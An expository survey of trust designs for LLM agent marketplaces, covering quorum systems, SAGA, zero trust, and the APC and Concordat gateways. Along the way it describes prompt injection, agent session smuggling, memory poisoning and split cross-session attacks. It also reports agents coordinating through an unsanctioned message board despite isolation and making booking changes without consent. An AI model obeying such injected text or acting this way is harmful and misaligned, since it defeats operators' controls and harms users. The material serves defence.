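A partner can be polite, punctual and wrong. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, respond to the Trust Paradox study by scoring these qualities separately. Their system gives each agent five scores, including one for accuracy and one for conduct, and each score comes from repeated checks. A failed check counts three times as much as a passed one in their simulation. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, its score settles at

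ρ ÷ (ρ + 3(1 − ρ)).

An agent that is right 90% of the time gets 0.75, and one that is right 30% of the time gets about 0.13. The system then combines the scores T₁ to T₅, with weights α₁ to α₅ that add up to 1, into

(α₁T₁⁻⁶ + … + α₅T₅⁻⁶)^(−1/6).

The negative power pulls the result towards the lowest score. With equal weights, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.76, but this formula gives 0.26. A low accuracy score also reduces the other scores before the system combines them. An agent keeps access to a risky tool only while the combined score stays above a threshold, so it can't make up for poor accuracy by being agreeable.

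Nipu and colleagues tested this in a numerical simulation of one agent, without a language model. The agent passed about 90% of its checks for 80 steps. Its accuracy then fell to 30% while its conduct stayed at 93%, and the system withdrew its access an average of 3.1 steps later. The speed probably depended largely on where they set the threshold. Two or three failed checks would lower the accuracy score only from 0.75 to about 0.68, so the agent's combined score must have been close to the threshold before its accuracy fell. They don't report how often an honest agent would lose access by chance.

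The distinction between conduct and accuracy is useful even if the test was limited. But the system needs a source for its checks, as do the trust scores that Shi and colleagues proposed. If A could easily verify every answer from B, it would need much less trust in B. The system also relies on a controller that scores each agent and grants its access. A compromised controller could get a bad agent accepted everywhere, much as DigiNotar's compromised servers did for a false website.

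### The case for a common rule

The main advantage of shared trust is that strangers can deal with each other at once. If 200 buyers and 50 suppliers had to establish trust pair by pair, they would need up to 10,000 introductions. With a shared registry they need 250 registrations, and a supplier that joins in the morning can take orders from any buyer that afternoon. Similarly, people on the web can open a secure connection to a shop they have never visited without first getting its key some other way.

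A common rule is also easier to audit, because an inspector can examine one registry, one admission policy and one fault threshold instead of 250 private arrangements. If the rule is wrong, its maintainers can correct it in one place. This only helps if someone inspects it, and the DigiNotar case shows how hard it is to rely on the operator to report its own failures.

The same reach lets the marketplace exclude a bad party everywhere with one decision. If D cheats a buyer, the marketplace can remove D from the registry, which protects the other 199 buyers even if they never learn what happened. A public reputation record can also warn them, but each buyer has to check it and decide what to do. Exclusion works less well if D can register again under a new name, and a mistaken exclusion cuts an honest supplier off from all its customers at once.

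These benefits depend on the shared assumption being an explicit rule. Default trust among LLM agents lets agents that don't know each other deal immediately, but it comes from how the models respond to messages, so there is no policy to inspect and no list from which to remove a compromised agent. A platform could add both, for example by registering its agents and checking each request against a published policy, but the agents would then no longer trust one another simply by default.

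## Trust given separately to each counterparty

A buyer that has dealt with B for two years and met D yesterday has good reason to treat them differently. Under a common rule, every agent makes the same assumption about who may fail, but a designer can let agents distinguish between counterparties. In one design, a group must still agree on matters such as whether order 17 stands, but each member chooses its own assumptions about the others. In another, each agent's owner decides who may contact the agent and how often.

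### Private lists of who may fail

Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, developed the first design from an earlier proposal by Damgård and others. Each agent lists its *fail-prone sets*, the largest groups of agents that it assumes may fail together. If A lists {C, D}, it allows for faults in C, D or both. Each agent also has *quorums*, groups whose matching answers are enough for it to act. The simplest way to choose a quorum is to take everyone outside one fail-prone set. For A, this gives the quorum {A, B}, so A can continue if C and D both stop responding.

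To stop two agents from reaching opposite conclusions, every quorum of one must overlap with every quorum of the other, and the overlap must not be a group that both think may fail. Such quorums exist exactly when the lists meet the *B³ condition*:

F_i ∪ F_j ∪ F_ij never contains every agent.

Here i and j are any two agents, or the same agent twice. F_i is any set on i's list, F_j is any set on j's list, and F_ij is any group that both agents accept may fail together. Agent i may act without hearing from F_i, agent j may act without hearing from F_j, and the members of F_ij may lie to both. If the three sets together include every agent, no honest agent is left to keep i and j consistent. If every agent lists all groups of f members, the three sets contain at most 3f agents, and the condition becomes the usual threshold, n > 3f.

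### How extra caution can split a group

Suppose A, B, C and D each trust themselves and accept that any one of the other three may fail. A also accepts that C and D may fail together, perhaps because they run on the same language model. Each agent's list of sets that may fail meets the condition on its own, since no set includes the agent itself.

A lists {C, D}, C lists {A}, and both accept that {B} may fail. Together, these three sets cover all four agents, so no choice of quorums can work.

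Suppose B is hostile and the others are honest. A must be able to act without C and D, so it acts when its own answer matches B's. C must be able to act without A, so it acts when its own answer matches those of B and D. If A votes that order 17 is void, C and D vote that it stands, and B tells A that it is void but tells C that it stands, then A and C end up with opposite records.

Only one agent failed, and both A and C had allowed for that failure. Requiring three matching votes, the common threshold for four agents, would have prevented the split. A's extra caution caused it, because an agent prepared to lose C and D together must act on fewer answers. A could fix this by removing {C, D} from its list, or C and D could both assume that B never fails. A's choice of whom to trust therefore has to take the other agents' assumptions into account.

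### Honest agents that guess wrong

Even compatible lists can be mistaken. Cachin and Tackmann call an honest agent *wise* in a given run if one of its fail-prone sets contains all the agents that failed, and *naive* if none does. An agent can't tell which it is, because it doesn't know which agents have failed.

They give an example with five agents, whose lists meet the B³ condition:

| Agent | Which others it accepts may fail together |
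|---|---|
| A, B and D | Any one other agent |
| C | One of A and B, together with one of D and E |
| E | B and D |

Suppose B and D are faulty. C and E are wise, but A is naive because it allowed for only one failure. A changes order 17 from "stands" to "void" in a shared record. It receives confirmations from B, D and E, which together with A form one of A's quorums, so it treats the change as saved. The message to C is still on its way.

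C then looks up the order. Its own copy is marked "stands", and B and D send it the same old entry. These three form a quorum for C, so C concludes that the order stands. Checking A's digital signature doesn't help, because A did sign the old entry. C gets the wrong answer because A's assumptions were wrong, even though its own were correct. The protocol guarantees an up-to-date reading only when the writer and the reader are both wise.

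### How deep trust has to go

Earlier protocols for reaching agreement with private lists needed a *guild*, a set of wise agents that contains a quorum for each of its members. The run above has no guild, because the only quorum of honest agents available to C or E is {A, C, E}, and A is naive.

*Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring a guild defeats the purpose of private lists. It combines the private lists into a common list that, for each possible guild, tolerates the failure of every agent outside it. Whenever a guild exists, this common list serves wise agents as well as their own lists do, and naive agents better.

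A weaker requirement called *depth* replaces the guild. Every honest agent has depth 0. An agent has depth 1 if it has a quorum of honest agents, which makes it wise. It has depth 2 if it has a quorum whose members all have a depth of at least 1, and so on. Members of a guild have infinite depth.

| Depth | What a known protocol can guarantee to agents at this depth |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Consistent broadcast: no two recipients accept different messages, though some may accept none |
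| 3 | Reliable broadcast: in addition, if one recipient accepts a message, all do |
| 10 | Consensus: all settle on one answer |

Reliable broadcast and consensus are both impossible at depth 1. Nobody knows whether reliable broadcast is possible at depth 2, or how far below depth 10 consensus remains possible. The consensus protocol also needs a shared random coin, and it assumes a trusted dealer has distributed the coin's values in advance. All the agents rely on that dealer, whatever their private lists contain.

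A designer also cannot simply put private quorums into an existing protocol. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust (Extended Version)*, using a standard three-round method for giving all honest agents a large common set of inputs. They found a set of private quorums for which the method fails, because its proof depends on counting votes. They had to design a new protocol with extra rounds.

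For consensus, private lists gain little over a common assumption. In *Symmetry all the way down*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) take each private quorum, replace every member with one of that member's own quorums, and merge these into one larger quorum for everyone to use. They prove that the resulting common quorums work whenever at least one agent has depth 2. Therefore, if private lists make reliable broadcast or consensus possible in a given failure, a suitable common rule would too.

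In the five-agent example, for instance, C and E were prepared for two failures, which no common threshold for five agents can tolerate. But when two agents fail, any of A, B and D that remain honest are naive. Every quorum of C or E includes at least one of those three, so neither can get beyond depth 1, and consensus is impossible. So an ordinary rule that tolerates one fault in five covers every failure that leaves consensus possible.

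Private lists can still provide consistent broadcast in some failures that no common rule covers. Consistent broadcast is enough if A wants to make sure that no two suppliers accept different versions of its price list. Agents may also want to keep their lists secret. A suitable common rule still exists in that case, but how to construct it is an open problem because faulty agents can lie about whom they trust.

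### Making private choices compatible

Agents that each keep their own list of trusted counterparties have to coordinate those lists before they can use them, even if they have not yet agreed on anything. Two blockchain networks, the XRP Ledger and Stellar, let each participant list the others whose votes it will count. Early work on the XRP Ledger suggested that any two participants' lists needed to overlap by at least 20%. As Cachin and Tackmann recount, later analyses raised this to more than 40% and then to 90%, and found that the protocol can stall unless all the lists are the same. Companies and communities around both networks now publish recommended lists. Senn and Cachin (2025) observe in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* that the result resembles a centralised system with common trust.

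One proposal is to offer agents a menu of assumptions designed to be compatible. Each option treats one attribute, such as operating system or location, as the best predictor of failure. Suppose a marketplace has 28 agents, one for each combination of four language models and seven hosting companies. An agent that chooses the model as its predictor can allow for the failure of all seven agents on one model, plus one agent on each of the other three, ten in total. An agent that chooses the hosting company can allow for the failure of any two companies, which is eight agents. Because the options are compatible, the two agents can choose without consulting each other.

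A common threshold for 28 agents tolerates any nine faults, so the first agent can tolerate only one more, and only if the failures fit the pattern it assumes. Four faulty agents, two on each of two models, would make it naive. The construction also needs exactly one agent for every combination of attributes, which an open market is unlikely to provide.

### A separate allowance for each partner

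Most dealings between agents involve two parties and need no group decision. For these, *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents and implements a system that lets owners control access to their agents separately for each counterparty. A central service called the Provider keeps a registry of owners and agents. Each owner gives the Provider a contact policy, whose rules set which agents may make contact and how many *one-time keys* each may use. Each key lets the other agent request one token, which covers a limited number of requests.

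Their example policy gives 15 keys to Alice's calendar agent, 10 to any other calendar agent at her company, 25 to each of the company's remaining agents and 100 to each of Bob's. Alice's calendar agent also fits the broader rules for the company's calendar agents and for all its agents, but only the most specific rule applies, so it gets 15. An agent that fits no rule gets no keys.

Suppose B, a supplier's agent, wants to send an invoice to A. The exchange has six steps:

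1. B asks the Provider for permission to contact A. The Provider checks A's policy, sends B one of A's one-time public keys with A's address and certificates, and reduces B's allowance by one.
2. B checks that A's owner signed these details. It then opens an encrypted connection to A, and each verifies the other's certificate.
3. B sends A the one-time key and its own registration details, which the Provider has signed. A checks both.
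4. A combines the secret half of the one-time key with B's long-term public key, while B combines its long-term secret key with the public half of the one-time key. By the mathematics of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, they arrive at the same shared key without sending it.
5. A creates a token that contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, a request limit and B's public key. It encrypts the token with the shared key and sends it to B.
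6. B attaches the token to each request. A checks that it issued the token to B, that the token has not expired and that B has requests left.

When the token runs out, B has to return to the Provider for another one-time key. The Provider never handles the requests themselves.

Because the token names B, a thief can't use it without B's secret keys, though these may well be on the same computer as the token.

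Syros and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack against their implementation, including expired tokens, tokens issued to someone else and contact outside the policy. The system rejected seven. In the eighth, A accepted a hostile agent with a valid token until the token ran out. The checks worked as designed, but the allowance is the main protection once a permitted partner turns hostile.

### What the allowance limits and what it costs

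If A's policy gives B 15 one-time keys and each token allows 50 requests, a hostile B can make at most

15 × 50 = 750 requests

to A before A's owner has to approve more. With 10 requests per token, the maximum is 150. Earlier expiry would reduce both figures. If A's owner notices the problem and blocks B at the Provider, B can get no new keys, which leaves at most the rest of its current token, up to 50 or 10 requests.

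The shorter token adds little delay. Syros and colleagues measured three tasks in which agents scheduled a meeting, prepared an expense report and wrote a blog post. They placed the agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider on the west coast of the United States, estimated the network delays from published measurements, and set a limit of ten requests per token. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. The expense report, the quickest task, took about 28 seconds without SAGA, so the increase was about 0.6%. For the blog post, which took about six minutes, the increase was under 0.05%. The Provider also takes about 0.2 seconds to register each owner or agent, but does so only once.

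The added time for m requests, with Q requests per token, is

(round trip to the Provider + 7 milliseconds) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up.

If each new token takes 0.165 seconds, the tokens for 100 requests take 0.33 seconds with a limit of 50 requests per token and 1.65 seconds with a limit of 10. By choosing the lower limit, A's owner adds about 1.3 seconds and cuts the maximum exposure to B by four-fifths.

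The larger drawback is the demand on the owner's attention, because an honest B also uses up its allowance. If B makes 30 requests a day, 750 requests last 25 days but 150 last only five. An owner who gets tired of approving more keys may raise the allowance to 75, which restores the original exposure of 750.

The limit also applies separately to each pair. If 200 buyers each give B 15 keys, and each key allows 50 requests, a hostile B can make 150,000 requests across the market. An owner still needs a separate spending cap to limit losses.

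### Three scopes in one system

SAGA mainly attaches trust to counterparties, but it uses all three scopes. The contact policy covers all of B's dealings with A. The token resembles trust in a single session, because it normally covers one task and both agents discard it when the task ends. All the agents rely on the Provider to keep the registry, enforce the policies and hand out keys correctly. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider may try to learn about its users but will follow the rules.

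This last assumption matters most if the Provider also issues certificates. The design gives that job to an outside certificate authority, and owners sign their agents' keys, so a dishonest Provider can't easily replace those keys. But in the prototype, the certificate authority runs as part of the Provider. An intruder who controlled both could issue false certificates for any owner, much as the intruder at DigiNotar did for websites.

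### A partner that changes behind its name

A supplier may replace its agent's language model overnight. SAGA doesn't detect this change, though it could matter a great deal. When B's owner registers it with SAGA, the owner signs B's name, device, network address and keys, together with the Provider's public key, but not B's model, instructions or tools. After the model changes, every signature is still valid and B keeps its remaining allowance, although A's two years of experience were with a different model. If the owner instead moves the same model to a new address, the old signature no longer matches, even though the move may be harmless.

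A change of owner sometimes shows in an agent's name. An agent's name in SAGA begins with its owner's email address, so a new owner who registers the agent again gives it a new name, and a rule for the old name no longer applies. But someone who buys the whole company may take over its email addresses, accounts and keys, and then the name stays the same. A rule that admits every agent at a company's domain admits the agents of whoever controls that domain.

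Private quorums have the same weakness. Suppose A assumes that C and D fail independently because they use different models. If D later switches to C's model, the two may fail together, but the protocol would not prompt A to update its list. A would be naive the first time they failed together.

A designer could have owners sign each agent's model version and a fingerprint of its instructions, and could cut the agent's allowance whenever either changes. This would reveal changes that owners report honestly, but not false reports or updates that the vendor makes without changing the version name.

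### Whether trust passes to a partner's partners

Suppose B subcontracts a delivery to X, a haulier's agent that A has never dealt with. What X can do to A depends on how B involves X.

If X contacts A under its own name, the Provider refuses unless a rule in A's policy covers X, so B's authority doesn't pass to X. A broad rule can still admit X by accident, for example if A accepts agents from the company X belongs to.

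If B gives X its secret keys and tokens, X can act as B. Syros and colleagues point out that X gains only B's permissions and remaining allowance, which limits the damage. But A sees only B's name, so it can't tell whether B or X sent a request.

B may also keep its keys and forward what X writes. A then receives a request from B with a valid token, but the request contains a false delivery date or a hostile instruction from X. SAGA's contact policy can stop X from contacting A directly, but X can still influence A through B because the policy doesn't limit whose words B may repeat. An owner who trusts B to deliver flour should decide separately whether to trust B's choice of subcontractors.

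When a group has to agree, each agent has to rely on its partners' partners. Depth measures this reliance. With the best known protocol, reliable broadcast guarantees A a correct result only if A has a quorum of honest agents, each member of that quorum has one too, and so does each member of those quorums. For consensus the chain has ten steps. The steps may lead back to the same few agents, as they do in a guild, but A can't judge its position from its own list without also knowing whom its partners trust and whether they are right.

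### One partner with many names

SAGA counts the allowance separately for each agent that makes contact. Syros and colleagues argue that their system prevents attacks with multiple identities because every agent must have a unique identifier and belong to a registered person. But one person can still own many agents. In their example policy, each of Bob's agents may use 100 keys. If Bob registers ten agents, they can use 1,000 keys between them. With one token per key and 50 requests per token, that allows 50,000 requests.

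Bob's agents can't use more keys than A's owner has uploaded. But if there are 500, five of his agents can use them all, and then no honest supplier can get a new token until A's owner uploads more. Counting the allowance per owner would fix this particular problem, and the names already contain the information the Provider needs to do so. It would not stop someone who registers several owners' accounts or escapes a bad record by returning under a new name.

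If each agent chooses whose answers to count, new names have no influence until somebody includes them. These private quorums therefore protect better against extra names than a common threshold, which counts every new member towards the total. Stellar relies on this to let anyone join without spending computing power or putting up money. But its participants don't know everyone else's choices, so no one can check in advance that those choices are compatible.

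## Trust limited to a single session

The narrowest option is to trust a partner for one session at a time. The best-known version comes from *Zero Trust Architecture*, US standards agency NIST's guide to protecting an organisation's data and services. Its third principle is that organisations should grant access to each resource "on a per-session basis".

### What the per-session rule requires

The rule was a reaction to networks that checked users once, at the edge, and then let them reach much of what was inside. NIST compares the area behind such a check to an airport's departure area, where everyone who has passed security counts as trusted. An attacker who gets past the check can move around freely. A zero trust design assumes that an attacker is already on the network.

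The organisation evaluates the requester before granting access, and grants only the privileges the task needs. Permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another. Access also has to end with the session, because a credential that still works after the session ends could be used to start the next one.

NIST's per-session rule allows trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently", which may be well before the session starts. However, NIST's definition of zero trust also refers to per-request decisions, which are stricter. In practice, each organisation's policy sets how often to re-check trust, for example after a fixed time or when the requester asks for something new. A designer who uses MCP or A2A also has to decide what counts as a session, since neither standard defines one exactly.

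When B asks to read A's delivery records under this design, the request first reaches an *enforcement point*, a gateway in front of the records. The gateway forwards the request to a *policy administrator*, which gets a decision from a *policy engine*. The engine bases its decision on B's identity, the state of B's device, the requirements for these records and any current threat reports. If the engine approves the request, the administrator creates a credential for the session and opens the connection through the gateway. The administrator can later pause the session to check B again. It closes the session when the work is finished, the time runs out or a security alert arrives.

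Every session still relies on these components. An attacker who controls the policy administrator can open connections that the policy forbids, and if the administrator goes offline, nobody can start work. NIST also warns that an attacker may trick a software agent into doing something the attacker has no permission to do. Agents may also be easier to impersonate, because some log in with a single key where a person would need a second proof of identity.

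An organisation can limit access to one session and still keep a record of the requester's behaviour. NIST distinguishes a *singular* evaluation, which treats each request alone, from a *contextual* one, which also considers the requester's recent history. Its example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the officer's permissions, so a singular evaluation may miss the change. NIST's guidance is the standard source for per-session access, and it recommends contextual evaluation, which relies on records kept across sessions, where the infrastructure allows it.

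NIST's principles cover work within an organisation or with its partners, and exclude anonymous users. An open market of agents would therefore have to register its suppliers before it could apply most of the principles. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on example systems. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes these as voluntary guidance.

### Permissions that narrow as agents delegate work

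An LLM agent can cause harm by combining actions that are each allowed. If an agent may read confidential recipes and send email, a hostile instruction can make it email the recipes to a competitor. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system to prevent this, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). A gateway outside the model holds a signed record of what the session permits. It checks every tool call against that record and against what the agents have already done in the session.

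The record's *scope* has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (T), the kinds of data it may handle (K) and the pairs of actions that may not occur in the same session (P). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, T₁ ∩ T₂, K₁ ∩ K₂, P₁ ∪ P₂).

The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it inherits the prohibitions from either. Suppose A asks a helper to compare prices:

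| | A's scope | The helper's role | What the helper gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Stock records, price lists, payment account | Price lists, supplier reviews | Price lists |
| Actions | Read, send outside, change payee, pay | Read, send outside | Read, send outside |
| Prohibited pairs | Change payee + pay | Read + send outside | Both pairs |

The helper can't open the supplier reviews, because A had no such access to pass on. It can read a price list, but after that it can't send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The pair that involves payment has no effect, because the helper can't pay anyone.

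The gateway enforces a prohibited pair by recording each type of action the session has used and refusing the second action of a pair if the session has already used the first. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can then cause a forbidden outcome, provided that someone has listed, for every such outcome, a pair of actions that the outcome requires, and that the gateway checks actions one at a time. The system also accepts lists of longer sequences for attacks that take three steps, such as reading a document, writing a copy and sending the copy to someone inside the company.

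### Why a helper can't reach further than its employer

Muruaga's second theorem concerns the damage an agent could do if an attacker took it over. The operator gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling. An agent's *blast radius* is the set of resources in its scope whose score fits within its remaining budget:

damage score ≤ ceiling − budget already used.

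The theorem states that this set never grows when one agent delegates to another. The proof covers both conditions. The helper's resources are the intersection of its employer's resources with other sets, so delegation can't add any. The helper's ceiling can't be higher than its employer's, and the helper starts with its employer's spending counted against it, so it can't have more budget left. The helper can therefore reach only resources that its employer could reach. The same argument applies at every later step.

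Muruaga gives illustrative scores of 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each agent's ceiling is 70% of the previous one. If all four resources are in scope, A starts with a ceiling of 0.90 and the session has already used 0.10, the theorem works out as follows:

| Agent | Ceiling | Budget left | Resources within reach |
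|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | Calendar, document, customer record |
| A's helper | 0.63 | 0.53 | Calendar, document |
| The helper's own helper | 0.44 | 0.34 | Calendar |

An attacker who takes over the last agent can reach only the calendar. The theorem allows the blast radius to stay the same at every step, so it shrinks in this example because of the 70% rule and the scores. If an operator gives the customer record a score of 0.3, the last agent can reach it too.

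### What APC stopped and what it cost

Muruaga first tested APC on InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 cases in which a tool's output contains a hostile instruction. Muruaga assumed that the model would obey the instruction and checked whether the gateway would block the resulting action.

| Rules in force | Data theft that succeeded (544 cases) | Direct harm that succeeded (510 cases) |
|---|---|---|
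| None | 100% | 100% |
| All the prohibited pairs | 0% | 60.4% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% |

Data theft takes at least two steps, so prohibiting a pair of actions can stop it. The direct harm that wasn't blocked needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. The last row shows that the results depend heavily on who writes the list.

The second test used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the model could not block it. Attempts to send out data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without APC, depending on the setting, and never with it. APC also cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attempts to alter things such as calendars or scheduled payments from 90.5% to 12.1%.

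Of 609 attacks, 18 still worked. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted a file after reading one, a pair of actions that was missing from the list.

These protections also blocked useful work. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions. In banking, the agent completed 68.8% of tasks without APC, 58.8% with APC and simulated approvals, and 50.0% with APC alone. In travel booking, the approvals eliminated the loss. The checks took under a millisecond, so the drawback is that the rules refuse some legitimate actions.

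The zeros show that the gateway enforces its rules, but writing the right rules is harder. Muruaga wrote the lists for benchmarks with known attacks, while a company would have to anticipate attacks it hasn't seen. In a direct comparison, an earlier system, Progent, also stopped every attack and let the agent complete about as many tasks. The results therefore support checks outside the model in general more than APC in particular.

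### Offering the model only the permitted tools

APC lets the model propose any action and then blocks the forbidden ones. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) hides each tool from the model until its use is permitted. The idea comes from session types, a formal way to describe the order of messages in a conversation.

In Concordat, a protocol is a state machine: a set of states, a starting state, one or more final states, and a rule that gives the actions allowed in each state and where they lead. An agent that handles refunds might have these steps:

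1. At the start, the model can only verify the customer's identity. If that fails, the session ends with the refund denied.
2. Once the customer is verified, the model can propose a refund.
3. The refund then waits for a human decision. The model can request approval but can't give it.
4. The session ends with the refund either paid or denied.

On each turn, the software gives the model only the tools for the current state. If the model calls another tool by name, the call fails before it has any effect. The software also checks in advance that every state in a protocol can lead to a final one. If a programmer extends this refund agent with an "instant refund" tool that skips the approval, the software rejects the new agent.

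Each session can also have a budget for model usage, tool calls and money. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's allowance is deducted from the first's, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with ten tool calls left could have handed over minus five and ended up with fifteen. The rule was sound, but this small coding mistake could have defeated it until Sikaroudi fixed it in the next release.

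### A customer who won't say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe each change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi modified the customer to respond to the agent's first request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asks again.

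The Concordat agent could look things up at any time, but it could change bookings only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
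| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. The standard agent with Claude Haiku followed the rule in all 50 tasks when customers cooperated, so a test with only cooperative customers would have missed the problem. The benchmark's own score also missed most of the violations in the first Claude Haiku run. Eight of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

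Sikaroudi points out that the gate and the metric use the same definition of "yes", so the zeros were guaranteed. The informative result is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi checked 49 of these changes by hand and found arguable consent in only two, where the customer had said "go ahead".

A keyword is also weak evidence of consent, since "yes, but not that one" would unlock the booking tools. As Sikaroudi describes the airline protocol, one "yes" makes every booking tool available until the customer's next message. The agent could therefore describe one change and make another, and the metric would count the second as confirmed. A button tied to the exact change would be safer.

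With Claude Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human, while the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then added instructions telling the agent to explain why a clear "yes" was necessary and ask again. In the gpt-4.1 test, which used these instructions, the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the standard agent. The model had also changed, so the instructions may not have caused the improvement.

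### A hostile partner in a valid session

Checks at the start of a session don't help if the partner that passes them is hostile. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research team, demonstrated this over A2A in October 2025 with an attack it calls *agent session smuggling*. A financial assistant asked a hostile research assistant for market news. The research assistant used the open session to send further questions and requests before returning the news as expected.

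In one demonstration, the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it bought ten shares the user hadn't asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the news.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in real use. Its two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The connection was valid throughout, and the attack relied on the financial assistant complying with its partner.

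Unit 42 mainly recommends having a person approve sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence. It also suggests comparing each message with the session's purpose and ending the session if the conversation drifts. Signed agent cards prevent impersonation but don't show whether a genuine partner has turned hostile.

The two systems above would probably have blocked the share purchase. APC refuses actions outside the session's declared purpose, and Concordat could withhold the purchase tool until a person approved. The leak is harder to prevent, because the financial assistant had to send its partner messages to get any news. The assistant would have had less to reveal if its context had contained only the information needed for the market report.

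Long sessions bring a further risk because agents replace old parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent fresh permission for each request, based on the conversation so far. The system correctly blocks a transfer requested in hostile text, but the summary then lists that transfer as unfinished work, so the system permits one transfer to the attacker's account. The paper proposes keeping the user's own messages unchanged and basing permissions only on those, while the agent still works from the summary.

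### What memory carries into the next session

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and read them in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes the process with two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)
cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

After each session, the agent updates its memory with the record of that session. Before the next session, it searches that memory for anything relevant to the new task and adds what it finds to the model's input.

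If B's reply in session 3 contains a hostile sentence, that sentence becomes part of τ₃. The update may then save it in M₃, and the search may retrieve it as c₄ when A deals with C in session 4. The attacker doesn't need access to session 4, A's instructions or its memory software. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker controls only what an outside tool returns.

A separate token for each session doesn't stop this, because A is allowed to open its session with C, and A itself then acts on the sentence. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that hostile documents can make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user. Even after the document is gone, these memories can affect which tools an assistant uses. Telling the models to be careful worked inconsistently.

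Muruaga's threat model for APC excludes attackers who work across sessions. When Muruaga split an attack so that the agent read data in one session and sent it out in another, APC allowed both steps. Each session starts with an empty history, so neither contained the prohibited pair of steps. An attacker still needs some way to carry the data between sessions, and shared memory is an obvious one.

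An attacker can also divide an attack among many more sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes hostile instructions split across more than 50 sessions, with one harmless-looking fragment in each, so a detector that examines each session separately finds nothing. The proposed defence keeps a limited record of earlier sessions and checks new activity against it.

A could erase everything after each session, but it would lose its two-year record of B's deliveries. It could also keep a separate memory for each counterparty and recall text from B only when dealing with B. This would keep B's influence out of C's orders, but A could no longer use B's prices when negotiating with C. Perhaps the best compromise is to share only structured facts, such as prices, dates and amounts, which leave little room for a hidden instruction. Prevention matters because a poisoned memory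 is hard to clean later.

Isolation may also fail in practice, so designers have to verify it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments had coordinated an attack through an unsanctioned message board. Ordinary software faults can also undermine isolation. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) praises the session isolation in the design of CORAL, a protocol for agents that trade services, but finds that its public implementation failed to authenticate and authorise agents properly at the gateway.

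### Twenty small losses

The main objection to trust per session is that small losses add up. Suppose A limits each session to 100 euros, and B takes the money without delivering. If A remembers nothing about B, B can open another session and do the same again. After 20 sessions, A has lost

20 × 100 = 2,000 euros,

although no session exceeded its limit. A lower limit doesn't solve the problem. At 50 euros per session, B needs 40 sessions to take the same amount.

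The answer is to add a second limit for each counterparty. A could allow B at most 300 euros in orders that it has paid for but not received. After N sessions without a delivery, A's loss is then at most

min(100 × N, 300) euros.

B can cheat in three sessions, but the fourth payment would take it over the limit. An honest B can still sell A 2,000 euros' worth of flour over 20 sessions, because each delivery frees another 100 euros. If A also stops ordering after the first missed delivery, it may lose only 100 or 200 euros, depending on how soon it notices.

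*AGATE* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions as they run, lets a permission set both kinds of limit, a maximum for each call and a maximum for all calls together. A request has to fit within both. For the limit on B to work, A also has to store the running total somewhere that a new session can't reset.

Tokens that work only once don't replace this total. Suppose A pays B 100 euros and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. A's model has no record of whether the payment went through, so it gets a new token and pays again. B receives 200 euros for one order, even though each token was used only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this *semantic replay* and proposes CapLease, a system that ties the count to the original approval. Retries and delegated agents then draw on the same allowance, even after a crash.

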